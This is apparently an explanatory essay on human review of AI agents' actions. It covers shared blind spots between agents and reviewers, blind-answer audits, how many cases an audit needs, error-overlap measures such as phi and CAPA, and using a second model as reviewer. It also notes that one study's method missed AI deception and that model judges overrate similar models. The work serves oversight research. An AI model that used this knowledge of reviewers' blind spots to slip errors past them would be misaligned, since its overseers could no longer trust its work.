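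If no suitable person is available, an agent can give its user a way to obtain new evidence. Suppose an agent writes a payroll script, and an accountant who reads it finds nothing wrong. Running the script on last month's hours and comparing the results with what the bank paid could reveal an error they both missed. The expected results have to come from somewhere other than the agent, because if the agent misread the overtime rule and also calculated the expected payments, the script will pass the test despite the error.

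Breaking a decision into smaller questions can also help, but only if the human answers them. On the cultural-knowledge questions in Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The smaller questions must also be about the possible error. Shi and colleagues report that this method failed to detect deception in earlier experiments because the questions asked what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

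### Training the agent to make different mistakes

A designer can also reduce the overlap in errors by changing the agent. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar trained a model together with its rule for asking people, so that the model concentrated on cases people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag's method, described earlier, uses the same idea.

When a human reviews every action, this means penalising each of the agent's errors in proportion to the chance that the human would miss it. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and its user catches 80 of them. Training removes 15 of the 20 errors that the user misses, but adds 30 that the user always catches. The agent now makes 115 errors, but the user misses only 5. With L = 100 and K = 10, preventing 15 missed errors reduces the total loss by 1,500, while losing 30 correct actions increases it by 300.

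Training an agent to do well on the cases people get wrong is the reverse of training it on human approval, which removes the errors people notice. The training data must include cases where people were wrong and someone later established the right answer, because approvals alone don't show what people missed. The resulting agent makes more errors when it acts alone, and it is fitted to the weaknesses of particular people. If a novice's usual mistakes guided the training, the agent may not suit a security engineer, or the same novice after a year of practice.

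Prompting is an alternative that takes fewer resources, but Byun and Wilder's contrarian prompt made a model less accurate as well as less like people. Shi and colleagues' study used training on records of where humans and a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, were right or wrong, and the gains were inconsistent. That training improved only the choice between the human's and the model's answers, without changing which mistakes the model made.

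### The cost in the user's time

A user can approve a proposal in seconds, but working out their own answer usually takes longer. Showing evidence also adds time. Every form of help Jain and colleagues tested increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and evidence increased it more than some of the others. An agent that asks for independent answers therefore can't ask as many questions in the time its user is willing to give.

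Suppose a user has 30 minutes, and the agent plans 120 actions, of which 12 are wrong. Reviewing a proposed action takes 15 seconds, so the user can review all 120. Judging one from scratch takes three minutes, so they can judge only 10. As in the adoption example, when they judge from scratch they catch 75% of errors and wrongly object to 25% of correct actions. When they see the proposal first, they adopt 60% of proposals, catch only 30% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct actions.

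| How the agent uses the 30 minutes | Errors caught | False objections | Net saving (L = 100, K = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of all 120 actions | 3.6 | 10.8 | 252 |
| Independent answers on 10 random actions | 0.75 | 2.25 | 52.5 |
| Independent answers on 10 doubtful actions, 4 of them wrong | 3 | 1.5 | 285 |

Asking for independent answers is better here only if the agent can find 10 actions of which at least 36% are wrong. An agent that can't tell which of its actions are doubtful would do better to ask for quick approval of everything. Even if the agent chooses the 10 actions well, the user never sees the errors that the agent is confident about.

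## How can the overlap be measured from an agent's own records?

An agent that asks only when it is in doubt has no record of what people would have said about its confident mistakes. The catch rate in its logs covers only the cases it doubted, and usually overstates how well people catch its errors. To find the true rate, a designer also has to collect human answers on some cases where the agent was confident.

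### What ordinary logs leave out

In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, the agent made 100 errors and asked about 52 of them, and the human caught about 39. The catch rate calculated from the log would be 75%. But 36 of the 48 errors the agent didn't ask about were in the blind spot, where the human catches only 10%. If the agent had asked about all 100 errors, the catch rate would have been 52%.

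Approval logs have other problems. People saw the proposal before they answered, so the log mixes errors they would have missed anyway with errors they missed because they went along with the agent. The log may also fail to identify the bad proposals. If a company learns of an error only when somebody objects or something breaks, shared errors are the most likely to stay hidden. Suppose people catch 54 of an agent's 100 errors, and half of the 46 they miss come to light later. The records then contain 77 errors, and the catch rate appears to be 70% instead of 54%. False objections are hard to count too, because a blocked action never runs and there is no outcome to show that it was safe.

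### What agreement leaves open

Designers may be tempted to count how often agent and human agree, because this doesn't require the right answers. Byun and Wilder point out that a scientist can cheaply collect a language model's forecasts for many experiments, while running the experiments is expensive. But agreement alone can't show how far errors overlap. On a yes/no question,

agreement = 1 − eA − eH + 2j

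The same agreement rate fits very different catch rates, as these three cases with 85% agreement show.

| Agent wrong | Human wrong | Both wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A designer who knows both error rates can solve the equation for j, but the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. In the second case, someone who believed each party erred 9% of the time would calculate a catch rate of 83%.

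Agreement between an agent and its users may also fall simply because the agent has improved. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares vision models with people by how often a model gives the typical human's answer. A model's accuracy equals this agreement rate plus the share of cases in which it is right and the typical human is wrong, minus the share in which both make the same error. A model that learns to solve cases people get wrong therefore agrees with them less.

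### An audit with blind answers

An audit avoids these problems if it follows six steps:

1. Draw cases at random from everything the agent did, including cases it was sure of.
2. Ask people for their own answers without showing them the agent's.
3. Establish the right answer by a third route.
4. Count the cases in which both were right, only the agent was right, only the human was right, and both were wrong.
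5. Calculate the catch rate and the false-objection rate for each kind of case.
6. Repeat the exercise with the proposal shown, and let chance decide which cases people see this way.

The third step is usually the hardest. Shi and colleagues excluded any task for which they couldn't obtain the model's answer, the human's answer and the right answer separately. For an agent, the right answer might come from a test on real data, a bank statement that arrives later, or a specialist who has seen neither answer. It must not come from a source that could have misled the agent or the user. If both trusted a faulty data sheet, and the auditor checks their answers against the same sheet, the auditor will count a shared error as a correct answer.

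Random mistakes in the reference answers have the opposite effect, making the overlap look larger. Suppose the agent and the human each err in 5% of yes/no cases, independently, so the true catch rate is 95%. Suppose also that the reference is wrong in 2% of cases. In most of those cases, both parties are right but are counted as wrong. Over 1,000 cases, the apparent number of shared errors rises from 2.5 to about 20. The apparent catch rate falls to 70%, and phi, the correlation between their errors, appears to be 0.25 instead of zero. An auditor should therefore recheck every case in which both seem to have made the same mistake.

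This distortion is smaller when errors are common. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of each dataset's reference labels to be correct. They found a phi of 0.41 between humans and models. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random on yes/no questions, that would explain only about 0.05 of it, because humans and models were each wrong in more than a third of cases anyway.

The sixth step separates mistakes caused by seeing the proposal, through anchoring or other effects, from mistakes that people would make anyway. If people catch 60% of the agent's errors when they answer blind and 36% when they see the proposal first, they would miss 40 of every 100 errors anyway, and seeing the proposal makes them miss another 24. In the adoption model, this means they adopt 40% of wrong proposals. If they adopt right proposals equally often, the false-objection rate should also fall by 40%.

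The two conditions must differ only in whether people see the proposal. Shi and colleagues found two faults in their own data that broke this rule. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted group mistakenly included older ratings that had no label. This gave it 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted groups. Voting is more accurate with more answers, so assistance seemed to do harm where it had helped. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the ratings from one assisted group. This difference produced most of the assisted group's apparent advantage. They corrected both faults before the main analysis.

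### How many cases an audit needs

The precision of the catch rate depends on how many of the agent's errors the sample contains. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, an audit needs

1.96² × q0(1 − q0)/0.1²

errors. This is largest when q0 is 0.5, where it comes to 96. If the agent errs in 5% of cases, a random sample has to contain about 1,900 cases to include that many errors. The table assumes that each blind answer takes three minutes.

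| Agent's error rate | Random cases needed | Hours of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 48 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 96 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 4,800 |

As an agent makes fewer errors, it becomes harder to measure how often people catch them. The false-objection rate is much easier to estimate. If the agent's error rate is 5%, the same sample includes more than 1,800 correct actions, which is enough to measure a false-objection rate of 10% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

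These numbers are for a single catch rate. Estimating the rate separately for four kinds of case, with the same precision for each, takes four times as many errors. Comparing blind answers with answers given after seeing the proposal takes 96 errors in each condition, and the difference is still uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. One misunderstanding can produce ten errors in the same job, so cases from one job add less information than unrelated cases.

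A designer can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the agent's doubtful cases and weighting the results to match the doubtful cases' true share. Suppose the agent errs in 5% of all cases, and the most doubtful tenth of cases contains 60% of its errors. The best split between doubtful and confident cases then reduces the sample from 1,920 to about 1,370. Most of the sampled cases are still confident ones, and only one in 45 of those is an error. The sample would therefore contain only about 22 confident errors, so the catch rate for those alone would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

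If automatic tests can easily show which of the agent's actions were wrong, people need to judge only those and a sample of the correct ones. But people may judge differently when the sample contains many errors, as participants did when they classified an unbalanced selection of galaxy images. Another method is to plant known errors among an agent's proposals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. This tests whether people catch mistakes the designer thought of, which may not be the ones the agent makes.

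A less precise audit is sometimes enough to decide whether to ask. In the running example, with L = 100, K = 10, c = 1, an agent that errs in 10% of cases and a false-objection rate of 6%, asking every time is worthwhile if the catch rate is above about 15%. If people catch 11 of the 20 errors in a sample of 200 cases, the true catch rate is probably between a third and three quarters. That range is too wide for comparing two reviewers, but all of it is above 15%, so asking is worthwhile if the errors are about equally severe. A sample of 20 errors may contain none of the rare, disastrous ones.

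### Which measure to report

The covariance of the errors, j − eA·eH, has a direct meaning. It is the share of all cases in which overlap costs the human a correction they would have made if errors were independent. But it becomes small when errors are rare, however completely they overlap. Phi corrects for this but, as noted earlier, can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. If e1 is the smaller error rate and e2 the larger, its maximum is

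sqrt(e1(1 − e2)/(e2(1 − e1)))

For an agent that errs in 2% of cases and a human who errs in 20%, the maximum is 0.29.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues base on Cohen's kappa, has the same problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as in the adoption model, error consistency equals the share of copied answers when two parties are equally accurate and the rest of their answers are independent. But if both parties find the same questions hard, they can produce the same value without any copying. When their accuracies differ, the difference also affects error consistency, as the second row of this table shows.

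| Agent wrong | Human wrong | Covariance | Phi | Error consistency | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.036 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 54% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.016 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 59% |

The human in the second row looks like the most independent of the three by phi or error consistency, but catches none of the agent's errors. A designer should therefore report the catch rate and the false-objection rate when the decision is whether to ask, because both are inputs to the formula for the value of asking.

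Differences in accuracy also complicate published comparisons. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image-recognition networks 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. In another experiment, which used black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%, so error consistency between them couldn't exceed 0.56. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data of this kind and concluded that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that many reported differences between networks are not statistically significant.

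They obtained margins of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of the same size from the audited cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure for each. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. In their simulations, the interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider when both parties were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Small samples of very accurate parties also tend to give values that are too low, because error consistency is zero whenever one party makes no errors in the sample. A small audit of a good agent can therefore make its errors look more independent of the human's than they are.

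Goel and colleagues developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) for language models. It combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option if they answered independently, kept their average probabilities of being right, and spread their wrong answers evenly. If only final answers are available, as with most people, the chosen option gets a probability of 1. On yes/no questions, CAPA is then the same as error consistency.

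How a measure treats different wrong answers matters when questions have more than two options. Suppose two parties answer four-option questions, each is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 25%. Error consistency is 0.375, and each party is right on 37.5% of the questions the other gets wrong. If they always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, CAPA is 0.49. If they do so in only a fifth of those cases, it is 0.15. A handover fails equally often either way, because a different wrong answer is still wrong. But if the agent sees that the answers differ, it learns that something may be wrong. CAPA is therefore more informative about an agent that uses agreement as a check than about one that hands over its cases.

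### Replacing the human with a second model

A second language model could answer thousands of audit cases in an afternoon or review every action the agent takes. How well this works depends on how often two models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using CAPA on 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so those were not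 the main cause of the trend.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer, and both studies would count that as a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Sometimes all 37 chose the same answer, which could reflect a misconception common to language models or a wrong key. The models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier, but Shi and colleagues' newer pair of models had more strongly correlated errors than models and humans did, which is consistent with the older results.

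A second model is a poor source of truth for an audit if it shares the first model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjustment for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as right, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study can't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, but a plausible mechanism is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it holds the same false belief. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason,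 and recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.

A second model may still be a better reviewer than a person. The table compares three reviewers for an agent that errs in 10% of cases, using illustrative values of phi.

| Reviewer | Wrong | Phi | Catch rate | False-objection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20% | 0.3 | 44% | 16% |
| Equally accurate model | 10% | 0.6 | 36% | 4% |
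| More accurate model | 5% | 0.6 | 56% | 0.6% |

The person catches more errors than the equally accurate model, but the more accurate model catches more than either, despite its high phi. A designer can't choose among the three from the correlation alone and should measure each one's catch rate on the same audited cases.

A second model can also help decide when to ask a person. Suppose the equally accurate model answers multiple-choice questions separately from the agent, and is right on 36 of the agent's 100 errors and wrong on 64. If it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those 64, as in Kim and colleagues' first set, the two models will agree on about 38 of the agent's errors and disagree on about 62. An agent that asked a person whenever the models disagreed would ask about those 62 errors. To learn about the other 38, the designer would still have to have people check a random sample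 of the cases on which the models agree.
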